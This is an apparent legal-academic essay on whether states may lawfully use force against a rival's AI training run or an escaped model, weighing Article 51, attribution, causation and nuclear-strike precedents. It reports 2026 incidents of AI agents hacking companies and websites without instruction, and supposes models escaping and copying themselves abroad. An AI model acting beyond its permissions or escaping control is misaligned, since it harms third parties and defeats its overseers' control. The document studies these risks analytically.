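Article 51 permits self-defence if an armed attack occurs "against a Member of the United Nations". In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that a state defending itself must be the victim of the attack. Another state cannot come to the victim's defence on its own assessment; the victim must declare that it is under attack and ask for help. This counted against the United States, because El Salvador did not formally do so until August 1984, long after the American operations had begun. A declaration is not sufficient, since the Court decided for itself whether El Salvador had suffered an armed attack.

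Suppose a government's model escapes and shuts down hospitals and power grids on every continent. Each affected state should still count as a victim, because Article 51 does not require a victim to be the only one or to have been singled out by the attacker. The developing state's own losses do not change this. A state that blew up a dam to flood its neighbour's towns would have attacked the neighbour even if some of its own villages were flooded too. On this view, each state that suffered grave harm could defend itself without a request from another state.

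During training, no state has suffered harm yet, and nobody can tell which countries the model would harm most, or whether it would harm any. All 193 UN members are at risk, much as they would be if one of them ran a careless virus laboratory. Most people would call that government reckless, but few would say it was attacking the rest of the world.

Treating every state at risk as a victim would also remove a practical safeguard. The Court's rules on declarations and requests stop a powerful state from appointing itself the defender of countries that do not want its help. If sharing a global risk made a state a victim, it would never need another state's request, and any government could bomb the data centre on its own judgment, even if every other government thought the model was safe or wanted the medicines it might produce.

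Both arguments are sound, but they apply at different times. Dozens of states could be victims after a disaster, but during a training run they are only at risk. A government that accepts self-defence against imminent attacks would have to show that its own country was about to suffer grave harm, and sharing in a worldwide risk is not enough.

Even if a model escaped and caused harm worldwide, that harm might not amount to an armed attack on any state. A model that disrupted banks for a day in 150 countries could cause enormous total losses without doing enough damage in any one country to meet the threshold for an armed attack. Nothing in the Nicaragua judgment suggests that the victims could combine their losses to reach it. The Court said in that case that states have no right to a "collective" armed response to acts that fall short of an armed attack.

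A state can have a legal interest in a breach of the ban on force without having a right to respond with force. Buchan describes the ban as an obligation owed to the international community as a whole, so a government might argue that a breach concerns every state, whoever suffers. But in the Court's view, a state that is not itself the victim may use force only when another state has suffered an armed attack, and only at the victim's request.

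### Whose conduct is it?

The International Law Commission (2001) set out the rules for attributing conduct to a state in its Articles on State Responsibility, which courts often treat as a statement of customary law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaks one of its obligations. The Commission's commentary adds that a state need not have intended harm unless the particular obligation requires it, so this rule does not settle the dispute about whether force must be intentional.

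If a government laboratory runs the peaceful programme, attribution is fairly easy. Article 4 covers every organ of the state, whatever its function, so a science ministry counts as much as an army. Article 7 also covers officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, provided they are acting in their official capacity. If an engineer at the laboratory disobeyed orders and connected the model to the internet to speed up an experiment, the state would be responsible for that act, even if it called the engineer a rogue employee.

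States are not generally responsible for what private people and companies do, and that includes an unregulated AI company. One exception is Article 5, which makes a state responsible for a private body that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a firm that guards prisoners. Developing a commercial AI model is not an exercise of governmental authority, even if the company needs a licence to do it.

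Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. How much control this requires was a central question in the Nicaragua case. The United States had funded, armed and trained the contras, selected their leaders and helped choose targets. But according to the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, an unofficial summary of the judgment, the contras remained responsible for their own acts. To be responsible for their violations of the laws of war, the United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which they committed them.

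The appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test in the *Tadić* case, asking whether a state had "overall control" of an armed group. That meant helping to plan and supervise the group's military operations as well as paying for and equipping it. The International Law Commission pointed out that the tribunal was trying individuals and had to decide which laws of war applied, not whether a state was responsible. The International Court of Justice has kept to its stricter test.

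Most government support for AI companies would not meet either test. Cheap land, electricity, tax relief and public contracts resemble the funding and equipment that the United States gave the contras, and usually come with much less direction. A government that merely buys the finished model has not controlled the training. If officials chose what the model should learn, supervised the run and ordered the company to continue after its engineers wanted to stop, the training could well count as the state's own conduct. Governments and AI companies may work more closely together as models become more important to national security, which would make it harder to tell whether the training was the state's conduct or the company's.

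Two judges in the Nicaragua case, Robert Jennings and Stephen Schwebel, thought the Court had made it too hard to hold a state responsible for an armed attack by a group it supports. Jennings objected that logistical support may itself be crucial. One could say the same of the electricity and chips that a government helps a company obtain. But both judges were considering support for people already fighting. Even on their broader view, somebody has to be using armed force, and a company training a model is not using any.

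Under Article 11, a state can also make private conduct its own afterwards by acknowledging and adopting it. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to maintain it, and the International Court of Justice held that the occupation had become an act of the Iranian state. A government could similarly adopt the conduct of a company whose model accidentally disabled a rival state's power grid, if it kept the grid down to extract concessions. Expressing satisfaction at the rival's trouble would not be enough. Before the model has harmed anyone, the only conduct the government could adopt is the training.

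### A model that nobody directs

The 2001 articles refer to organs, persons, groups and entities, and were not written with software that chooses its own actions in mind. No state is likely to argue that a model is legally a person. Lawyers could instead treat the model as a tool or, by analogy, as an official who disobeys orders.

If the model is a tool, the relevant conduct is that of the people who built, connected or failed to contain it. Buchan takes this approach. He says that when an army or intelligence agency deploys an AI system, the deployment is automatically attributable to the state, and the remaining question is what harm it caused.

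Comparing the model to a disobedient official would lead to much the same result while the model was doing a job for the state. If Buchan's defensive system malfunctioned and attacked foreign computers, Article 7 would suggest that the state could not avoid responsibility by saying that the system had exceeded its instructions. The comparison no longer applies once a model has copied itself to computers abroad and is pursuing its own aims, because it has stopped acting in any official capacity. It is then simpler to ask how the government let it escape.

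Under Article 8, the actions of a private company's model can be attributed to a state only if the state directs or controls them. In a loss of control nobody does, so the feature that makes the model so dangerous also makes its actions difficult to attribute to a government. A government that had directed the company's training could still be responsible for the training and its consequences, but one that had not would usually be responsible only for failing to regulate the company, which would breach a different duty.

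### From the training to the harm

Attribution identifies the conduct a state is responsible for, and causation determines which of the later effects of that conduct it is also responsible for. Buchan divides causation into factual and legal parts, and in a loss of control nearly all the difficulty is in the legal part.

For factual causation, international courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the state's conduct. If a government laboratory's model escapes and shuts down a foreign hospital, the test is easily met, because the model would not exist without the training. But states can escape responsibility too easily under this test when each of several causes would have been enough alone. In Buchan's example, several states launch cyber operations that would each disable the same military communications. None of the operations is a "but for" cause, since the others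 would have disabled the communications anyway. The same problem could arise if two countries' models escaped at once and both attacked the same power grid. A government could not defend itself by saying that a rival would have built an equally dangerous model a year later, because the later model did not do the damage.

The "but for" test also counts too many causes, since the model would not have existed without the chip manufacturer or the power station. Legal causation limits which causes count, and states describe the limit in different ways. Norway looks at how directly a cyber operation led to the harm. The United States asks whether the operation "proximately" resulted in it, which is less strict but less clear. Australia, New Zealand and the African Union refer to effects that the state could expect. A directness requirement would probably rule out most disasters caused by an escaped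 model, because the model would have to get out, find computers to run on and choose something to attack. Those steps would not necessarily break the chain of causation under Buchan's test, which is based on what a reasonable state would have foreseen.

He applies this to interference by outsiders. When hackers reprogram a military AI system to attack civilians, the state that deployed it may still be responsible if it should have known the system was vulnerable. But if its security was rigorous and the hackers did something unprecedented, their intervention breaks the chain of causation. A state whose model was stolen and misused might face similar questions, and lax security at its laboratories would count heavily against it.

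Buchan's closest example to the peaceful programme resembles Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. In the example, a state secretly places an AI cyber weapon on an isolated network at a foreign nuclear facility, and a technician there accidentally releases it onto the internet. Buchan would hold the state responsible for the resulting harm in other countries even if it had taken reasonable steps to contain the weapon, because a reasonable state would have foreseen that the weapon might escape. A court might judge a laboratory that trains a medical model at home less severely, because it has not planted a weapon anywhere, but its precautions would still not be a complete defence.

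### When the host state does not stop a private attacker

Some governments also claim a right that does not depend on attribution. They say that if a private group attacks a state from another country's territory, the victim may use force against the group there without the host government's consent, provided the host is unwilling or unable to stop it. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, finds explicit or implicit versions of this claim in South Africa's action in Zambia in 1980, Israel's in Lebanon in 1981 and Turkey's in Iraq in 1996. The United States relied on this claim when it killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011.

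Supporters of a right to self-defence against non-state attackers note that Article 51 mentions the victim of an armed attack but not the attacker. India has argued that it makes no difference whether the attacker is a state. Without such a right, a country could have no lawful way to stop repeated attacks that no government had directed.

The International Court of Justice has described self-defence as a response to an attack by a state. Brunnée and Toope, in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, conclude that the "unwilling or unable" claim lacks the consistent and widespread support needed to make it customary law. According to *The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the View from Pakistan*, many states, particularly in the Global South, see the claim as an attempt to rewrite the law of self-defence.

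*The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the Doha Strike* (Opinio Juris, 2026) describes how Israel's strike on Hamas officials in Doha in September 2025 renewed the argument over that doctrine. Qatar was mediating between Israel and Hamas at the time. A government may hold off acting against a group to keep negotiations open, while another government considers this a refusal to act against an enemy.

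Even if the claim is good law, it does not cover a company that is only training a model. Terranova says it applies where the private group "has undertaken an armed attack" against the victim. It concerns where a victim may respond and does not turn other activities into attacks. A host government that refused to stop the training would be unwilling to prevent something dangerous, but there would be no armed attack for it to suppress.

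Terranova mainly fears that private groups will use AI to launch attacks from poor countries that lack the means to stop them. She would remove "unable" from the "unwilling or unable" test, so that these countries do not lose the protection of their sovereignty merely because they are weak. But an unregulated company training a dangerous model is more likely to be in a rich country with capable police and courts, so a foreign government would have to argue that the host was unwilling to stop it. Once a model had escaped, every government might be unable to stop it, including the one proposing to bomb the data centre, and bombing would be pointless if copies were already running elsewhere.

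The argument would be stronger if an escaped model were destroying foreign networks, because there would be real damage to stop. That damage might qualify as an armed attack if an attack can exist regardless of who caused it. But it is hard to distinguish an attack without an attacker from an industrial accident. If a leak from a private chemical plant killed thousands of people across a border, few lawyers would call the leak an armed attack. The answer might change if the AI company knew what its model was doing and chose to keep it running, because the company would then look much more like an attacker.

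The host government could also solve the problem by cutting the power or consenting to foreign help. Under Article 20 of the 2001 articles, valid consent makes an act lawful in relation to the consenting state. A victim that bombed the data centre without asking first would struggle to show that it had no choice, especially if the host knew little about the programme.

A government that cannot name an attacker might instead plead necessity, a defence in Article 25 that does not require anyone else to have done wrong. It excuses an otherwise unlawful act if that act is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", which could describe a runaway model. But Article 26 rules out the defence for breaches of peremptory norms, the rules from which states may never depart, and most lawyers think these include at least the ban on aggression. The Commission's commentary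 also leaves the question of whether necessity can justify force to the rules on force themselves. The defence might excuse an emergency cyber operation that stayed below the level of force, but it is very unlikely to excuse an air strike.

### The incidents of 2026

AI models acted on outside systems without permission several times in 2026. *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (Tsvetelina van Benthem, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) lists some of the cases. OpenAI agents compromised Hugging Face, a company that develops computational tools, and others took over a German website and used it as a bulletin board for AI agents. An early version of Anthropic's Claude hacked three companies during training. An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website without being instructed to. The same year, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research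 model gained limited internet access, and Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

Neither the episode that led to OpenAI's pause nor the actions Anthropic reported came near an armed attack. Internet access may let a model do harm, but the access itself injures nobody. Anthropic called the impact of Claude's actions minimal. Both models belonged to private companies, and neither company suggested that a government had directed its model's actions. Van Benthem observes that the incidents she lists have not yet involved relations between states, though she thinks future ones might.

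For a similar event to be an armed attack, the model would have to kill people in another country or disable services they depend on, with effects comparable to those of a serious military strike. A government would also have to be responsible for the conduct, unless one accepts that private actors can carry out armed attacks. Most scholars would also require intent. If a government agency's model interfered with a foreign tax authority's website, lawyers would be more likely to treat it as a question of sovereignty than as an armed attack. Van Benthem cites the *Tallinn Manual*'s view that a state violates another's sovereignty if it infringes its territorial integrity or interferes with inherently governmental functions. The injured state could respond with countermeasures but not with force.

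Buchan considered software that is built to copy data but decides on its own to delete it or shut down networks. As far as he understood, the technology had not yet reached that stage. But in the year his article appeared, models hacked real organisations without being instructed to, so a government that now lets a more capable model escape will struggle to persuade a court that the escape was unforeseeable.

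OpenAI's pause also bears on whether force would be necessary, because the company halted the training without any foreign state using force. As long as a developer or its government is able and willing to stop a dangerous run, another state has little basis for claiming that only force would work.

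## What have states accepted as grounds for striking nuclear programmes?

No state has yet bombed a data centre to stop a training run, so the best evidence of how governments would judge such a strike is how they judged attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran in February 2026. If other governments accepted any of these attacks because the target state was developing a dangerous weapon, a state that feared a rival's AI could cite that attack as a precedent.

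### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that was almost finished but had never operated. France had so far delivered about 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 per cent, a grade suitable for bombs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had accounted for all of it that January.

Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, invoked Article 51. He told the UN Security Council on 12 June that another 24 kilograms of enriched uranium would soon arrive, giving Iraq enough for one bomb, and that the reactor would start up within weeks. He did not say that Iraq was weeks away from an attack. He estimated that Iraq would have been able to make nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s. Israel struck before the reactor started up because bombing it after that would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad.

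Blum complained that his critics' view of the law would allow Iraq to build something that could kill several hundred thousand Israelis, but forbid Israel to stop Iraq before it finished. Supporters of strikes on dangerous training runs could make the same complaint. But Israel's case in 1981 rested on more than the reactor. Blum also said that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948 and had refused to sign an armistice, and that senior Iraqis had talked of an Arab atomic bomb.

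Other governments rejected the claim of self-defence, for different reasons. At the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981), Uganda's ambassador, Olara Otunnu, said that having a nuclear research centre was not an armed attack, and that even a state of war would not justify everything. He added that months of planning and rehearsal did not fit Webster's test of a necessity that leaves "no moment for deliberation". Spain's ambassador said the Charter gave no state a right to take preventive action as "judge, party and policeman". Britain's ambassador, more cautiously, said that Israel had not been responding to an armed attack and that there had been no "instant or overwhelming necessity". His wording did not rule out force against an imminent attack. At a later Council meeting, Ireland said it was deeply worried that Israel claimed a right to do the same again.

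On 19 June the UN Security Council, in *Resolution 487 (1981)*, unanimously condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter. It said that Iraq was entitled to redress and that all states, including Iraq, had a right to develop peaceful nuclear programmes. It imposed no sanctions on Israel, although Iraq had asked for them.

The resolution is strong evidence against a right to bomb a weapons programme, but many governments also thought that Israel had its facts wrong. France said it would be absurd to build a reactor like Osirak to make a bomb, because there were simpler ways. Britain did not believe that Iraq could produce the material for one. The IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, told the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981) that inspectors would easily detect missing fuel, and would see the extra uranium that Iraq would have to place around the reactor core to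 make much plutonium. One could argue that the Council condemned a mistaken strike and did not decide whether a state may attack a real weapons programme. That argument does not fit well with the objections of Uganda and Spain, which would have applied even if Iraq had been building a bomb.

The United States voted for the resolution, but its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, criticised Israel only for not exhausting diplomacy. She also quoted President Reagan's remark that Israel might sincerely have thought it was defending itself. In Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*, Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, cites a firmer American statement from 1981 that a state's "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" is not a sufficient basis for defensive force. If the United States still held that view, it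 would struggle to justify bombing a Chinese data centre because of what a finished model could do.

### Syria, 2007

On 6 September 2007, Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. The following April, the United States said the building had been a nearly completed reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria denied this, but in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it had very likely been a reactor. Israel did not officially admit to the strike until 2018. It sent the Security Council no letter claiming self-defence, the Council passed no resolution, and very few governments condemned the attack.

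Senaratne and Mahingoda argue in *Critical Analysis of the Eroding Threshold* that the strikes on Osirak and al-Kibar helped to make force against suspected weapons programmes seem normal. That may be true politically, but the silence after al-Kibar is poor evidence of what states thought the law allowed. Silence can show that states accept a legal claim if they know about it and have reason to answer it, but Israel had not made one. Syria had reason not to press the matter, because a secret reactor would have breached its obligations to the IAEA. Some governments were probably relieved that the reactor was gone, and others may have seen no point in defending Syria when it denied having lost a reactor.

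### Iran, June 2025

On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, missile sites and people involved in the nuclear programme. Nine days later, the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran's programme was far more advanced than Iraq's had been. Iran was producing highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA's board had just found that it was not complying with its inspection obligations. But the US Director of National Intelligence had testified in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, as Khachatryan recalls in the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*.

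*Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon, 2025) includes a letter in which Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, set out the legal case for striking Iran. Sa'ar wrote that Iran had sped up secret work on a weapon, and that this was the "last window of opportunity" to stop it. He also cited the hundreds of ballistic missiles Iran fired at Israel in April and October 2024 and its support for armed groups that attacked Israel, said that more such attacks were imminent, and referred to an "ongoing armed conflict". He did not say which of these grounds would have been enough alone, so a government could endorse the letter without accepting that weapons development by itself justified the strikes.

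The United States separated the purpose of its strikes from their legal basis more clearly. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (2025), Dorothy Shea wrote that the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and to stop it "obtaining and using a nuclear weapon". But she based the right to use force mainly on the collective self-defence of Israel, which Iran had already attacked, and she described Israel's operation as the latest stage of an international armed conflict. A state lawfully defending itself may have good reason to destroy a weapons plant, but that does not make the plant an armed attack.

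Iran's ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, relied on Resolution 487 in his reply, *Letter dated 30 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (Iran's Mission to the United Nations, 2025), and noted that Israel had struck two days before the next round of nuclear talks. He also said that Iran had not carried out an armed attack on Israel or the United States, which is difficult to reconcile with Iran's two missile barrages against Israel in 2024. Finucane gives Iran a better answer by pointing out that both barrages followed Israeli attacks, including one that killed Iranian officials at a government building in Damascus. It is therefore disputed which state was acting in self-defence.

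At the Security Council's emergency meeting on the American strikes, Sierra Leone said there had been no clear claim of self-defence against an imminent attack, according to the United Nations' summary of the *9941st Meeting*. Iraq warned of a dangerous precedent. Kuwait, speaking for the Gulf states, called for restraint and an immediate end to military action. Unlike in 1981, the Council did not condemn the strikes, but this time the United States was one of the attackers and could veto any resolution condemning them.

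### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after talks in Geneva that both sides had agreed to continue. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The targets went well beyond the nuclear programme and included Iran's missiles, navy and political leaders. Iran's foreign minister, Araghchi (2026), said in a letter to the UN that the attackers had also bombed a heavy water plant and a uranium processing site on 27 March.

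The argument about development now needed more steps because the United States had bombed Iran's main enrichment sites eight months earlier. Mike Waltz wrote in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) that Iran was building missiles to shield its efforts to restore the nuclear programme. On this argument, the danger was that the missiles would protect the rebuilding, that the rebuilding would produce a weapon, and that Iran would use it.

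Israel relied on the programme more directly. Sa'ar argued that Iran's nuclear and missile capabilities would soon have reached a point where Israel could no longer defend itself effectively (Meletis 2026, *The attack on Iran at the UN*). This is very similar to the argument for stopping a bid for AI superiority. But Sa'ar again combined his argument with Iran's earlier attacks, its stated aim of destroying Israel and a continuing armed conflict.

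Waltz called the war "the latest stage" of an existing conflict. The US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (21 April 2026) developed this argument into the fullest defence of the war. In it, Legal Adviser Reed Rubinstein wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". He argued that the conflict had existed since at least June 2025 and that the ceasefire that month only paused it. On that view, the United States did not have to show that Iran was about to attack, or to assess again whether force was necessary and proportionate.

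Rubinstein went further in a footnote. He wrote that the law could not sensibly require a state to wait until an openly hostile enemy had a nuclear missile ready to launch, and that the last effective chance to act might come before the enemy had obtained a weapon at all. This is probably the best official support for treating development as a ground for force. But Rubinstein was writing about a state that had declared its hostility, and he did not rest the American case on this argument.

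### The argument about a continuing conflict

Finucane's main objection is that Rubinstein confuses the law on when a state may resort to force with the law on how the parties must behave once they are fighting. Capturing a single enemy soldier may be enough to trigger the law on conduct, because that law must protect prisoners and civilians from the start. If triggering it also removed the need to justify further force, a minor incident could open the way to unlimited war. Finucane points out that Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict when Russia invaded in February 2022, and that this did not make the invasion lawful.

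He also disputes the facts, pointing out that President Trump had announced an official end to the June 2025 war and that Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States after it. To support his view, Rubinstein quoted a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, one of his predecessors. Egan had said that a state need not show a new imminent attack before every action against an armed group, provided it had lawfully resorted to force against that group to begin with. Rubinstein cites no further authority for applying this to force against states, or for extending it from imminence to necessity and proportionality.

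As a fallback, Rubinstein makes the more conventional argument that a state deciding how much force it needs may consider a whole series of attacks, rather than only the most recent one. This is reasonable, since otherwise an enemy could attack indefinitely so long as it paused between attacks. But the argument requires that Iran was responsible for a series of armed attacks and that a response was still necessary in February 2026. In *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, Finucane (2026) had already argued that it was not necessary. The Omani mediators expected technical talks the following week.

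Khachatryan goes further and writes that the illegality of the war is not in dispute. Most international lawyers agree that the war is illegal, but the United States plainly does not. Others raised the idea of a continuing conflict before Rubinstein did. Two days after Israel's strikes began in June 2025, the law professors Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany published an article asking whether this was a new war or a new stage in an old one. More importantly for AI, much of the legal argument was about whether Iran had already attacked. That question would have mattered much less if developing a nuclear weapon were an accepted ground for force.

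### How other states received the war

Khachatryan is particularly critical of Western governments. Britain, France and Germany called on Iran to negotiate and avoided saying whether the strikes were lawful. Australia's prime minister supported the strikes as a way to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon. Khachatryan thinks such reactions help legitimise the idea that one state may attack another because of a capability the other might develop. He is right that future attackers will quote them. But the European statement took no legal position, and a government can support the aim of a war without believing the war is lawful. Australia came closest to accepting that developing a weapon is grounds for force, although its prime minister was describing the strikes' aim, and Israel and the United States had given several other grounds.

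The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2817 (2026)* responded to a complaint from the Gulf states about Iranian missiles and drones. Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression* (2026), noted that 136 countries co-sponsored the resolution, which condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours in the strongest terms. This support is better evidence that states object to Iran attacking countries it had no right to attack than that they approve of the war against Iran. A government could condemn Iran's attacks and still think that the United States and Israel had started the war illegally.

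### Has repetition changed the rule?

A government that wanted to bomb a data centre could point out that attacks on nuclear programmes have become larger and more frequent, and that the official response has weakened. The United States joined in condemning Israel's attack on Iraq in 1981 but took part in the attack on Iran in 2025. Israel and the United States have changed how they behave, and their allies now tolerate more.

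But repetition does not change custom by itself, and in their formal justifications states have shown little confidence that development alone justifies a strike. Lawyers often plead several grounds in case one fails, so the long lists of Iranian attacks do not prove that Israel and the United States doubted the argument about development. Rubinstein's decision not to rely on imminence is stronger evidence of doubt, because he had every incentive to claim as broad a right as he could and still chose a theory that depended on an existing war.

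The United States did something similar in 2003. Senaratne and Mahingoda note that its 2002 National Security Strategy had defended action against threats that were not yet fully formed. But the US letter to the Security Council about the invasion of Iraq relied mainly on resolutions the Council had already passed. Investigators later found no stockpiles of the weapons the government had cited in its public case for war.

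Many governments also still object to preventive force. Two closely allied states carried out the attacks, and one of them can veto any Security Council condemnation. Iran still relies on Resolution 487, which no later resolution has withdrawn. On this evidence, the rule against bombing weapons programmes has become harder to enforce, but states have not replaced it with a right to bomb them.

### From reactors to data centres

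Even if states came to accept the strikes on Iran, they might not accept a strike on an AI programme. Israel could cite Iranian leaders' calls for its destruction and missiles that had already hit its territory. The United States and China have no comparable record of recent attacks on each other. Of the four cases, the declared plan is closest to Israel's account of Iran, because the state has named its victim. But a rival would still be unable to cite earlier attacks, which are a large part of the justification in the Israeli and American letters.

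Iran had also promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and had accepted inspections. Breaking those promises would not be an armed attack, but inspectors could at least provide evidence that did not come from Iran's enemies. AI has no such system, which helps both the case for a strike and the case against one. In 1981 Japan said that Israel should have taken its suspicions about Osirak to the IAEA, and a government worried about a training run has no equivalent body to go to. But nobody independent could check whether that government's fears were justified.

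A peaceful AI programme somewhat resembles Osirak as Iraq and France described it, and other states would probably defend a right to develop AI for science and industry as they defended a right to nuclear energy. But in all the strikes on nuclear programmes, the attackers said they feared what a hostile government would do with a weapon, so the strikes are no precedent for using force against a programme because its owners might lose control of it. They offer even less support for bombing an unregulated company, because each of the nuclear programmes belonged to a state.

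The arguments about timing apply more easily to AI. Israel bombed Osirak before it started up because a later strike would have been too dangerous, and in 2025 Sa'ar wrote of a last window of opportunity. A government might likewise want to stop a training run before anyone could copy the finished model to other data centres. But such a deadline shows only when a strike would stop working. Although Iraq's reactor was weeks from starting up in June 1981, an Iraqi nuclear attack was years away by Israel's own figures.

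## When would an attack by a trained model be imminent?

A government may learn that its rival will finish training a powerful model next week. The rival's new capability is then imminent, but an attack may not be. Even states that allow force before an attack begins allow it only when an armed attack is imminent. People who argue for striking a training run often treat evidence that the model is nearly ready as proof that somebody is about to use it. The mistake is easier to see with ordinary weapons. A navy's neighbours may know months ahead when it will receive a missile submarine, but nobody thinks the submarine will attack them on that day.

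On the strictest view of Article 51, imminence is irrelevant, because a state may use force in self-defence only once an armed attack has occurred. Mary Ellen O'Connell defends this view in *Self-Defence, Pernicious Doctrines, Peremptory Norms* (2019), partly by citing the drafting of the Charter. The American delegation considered allowing self-defence in anticipation of an attack but decided against it. One delegate, Harold Stassen, explained that they did not want any state to exercise the right before it had been attacked. These discussions do not bind other states, but they carry some weight because the United States drafted Article 51. The case for striking a training run therefore has to start from the more permissive view, which allows self-defence against an imminent attack.

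### Closeness in time and the last chance to act

Lawyers who accept the use of force against an imminent attack disagree about what "imminent" means. Some mean that the attack is about to happen. Others mean that the victim is about to lose its last chance to prevent the attack, even if the attack is not about to happen. Marko Milanovic, whose views Middle East Eye summarises, treats the first as a temporal sense of the word and the second as a causal one.

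Adil Haque shows in Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"* that the last chance to stop an attack can come weeks before it or only minutes before it. An attack may be hours away, but the victim can still wait if a drone overhead could stop it in the final minutes. Or a state may be preparing to send an armed group across a border to carry out attacks that may be weeks away. The victim's last chance to stop those attacks is while the group is assembled, because it can't strike the group after its members have scattered.

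A model's owner could scatter its files in much the same way. An air strike might destroy them while they are in one data centre, but probably not once the owner has copied them to fifty others. This gives supporters of early strikes a good reason to prefer the last-chance account. But the group in Haque's example already has a mission to attack.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments fighting terrorist groups wanted a test that depended less on the clock. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles that drew on discussions among officials from several states. Principle 8 lists factors for judging whether an attack is imminent:

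- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would belong to a pattern of continuing armed activity
- the likely scale of the attack, and the harm it would do if nobody acted
- the likelihood of later opportunities to act effectively with less collateral harm

The United States endorsed Principle 8 in 2016, and Attorney General Jeremy Wright endorsed it for Britain in January 2017. According to *Attorney General's speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies*, the British government asks how certain an attack is, how soon it might come and how large it would be. It also asks whether this could be "our last clear opportunity to take action" and whether anything else could prevent the attack.

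Each of these questions assumes that somebody is expected to attack. A government that feared a rival's model could argue that the harm might be enormous and the opportunity to prevent it might be brief. But under Principle 8 it would also need a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that an armed attack is imminent, even if it did not know exactly where or how the attack would come. Wright was discussing terrorist groups that had attacked before and were plotting to do so again. He also said it was "absolutely not" Britain's position that a state may use force "to prevent a threat from materialising in the first place". Bombing a data centre to stop a dangerous model from coming into existence seems to fit that description, and Britain is one of the more permissive governments on this subject.

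Some critics thought Wright had already gone too far. According to Rights Watch (UK)'s *Most significant shift in a generation*, the threat must be specific and identifiable. Haque objected that Wright never said whether an attack must be imminent or whether it is enough that the last chance to act is about to pass. This is a serious gap, because a government could claim that almost any rival's weapons project will be harder to stop later.

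The American law professor Michael Schmitt restates his more precise version of the last-chance account in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). In his view, the adversary must have irrevocably committed itself to attacking, it must be able to attack ("if the adversary cannot attack, an attack cannot be imminent"), and the victim must be about to lose its last opportunity to defend itself effectively. If any of these conditions is missing, the force is preventive and therefore unlawful without the Security Council's approval.

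An unfinished model would seem to fail that condition. But when Schmitt applied the test to Israel's strikes on Iran, he thought it "not unreasonable" to relax the condition and treat a state likely to acquire a nuclear weapon soon as already able to attack. He concluded that one could argue the case either way. Nicholas Tsagourias, in the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law*, thought the strikes were a lawful response to an imminent attack.

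Kevin Jon Heller, in the Opinio Juris commentary on the last-window test, asks whether "near-term" acquisition means within a week, a month or a year. He also asks how likely acquisition must be, and whether the answer changes with the destructiveness of the weapon. These questions would be even harder to answer for AI, because nobody can predict exactly when a model will acquire a particular skill. Heller counts at most four states that support the test: Britain, the United States, Australia and probably Israel.

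Even the relaxed form of Schmitt's test requires the adversary to be committed to attacking. Similarly, according to *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a victim may use force after an attack has ended only if it expects the attacker to have the capacity and intent to strike again. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, sets a stricter standard, under which the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else. He finds no basis in Article 51 or in state practice for using force against an attack that is merely possible.

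### From a training run to an attack

To show that a training run will lead to an armed attack, a government has to establish four links:

1. The training finishes.
2. The finished model is capable of grave harm.
3. Somebody uses the model to attack, or it acts on its own.
4. The harm reaches another state and is grave enough to be an armed attack.

The uncertainty grows with each link. If each of the four links had a 90 per cent chance of holding once the previous ones had held, the whole chain would have only about a 66 per cent chance of holding. But Schmitt requires an attack that is "almost certainly going to occur".

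Of the four, the end of training is probably the easiest to predict. A foreign government could estimate the date from the number of chips, the electricity they use and reports from spies. The estimate could still be wrong by months, because developers extend some runs, restart others after faults and abandon a few.

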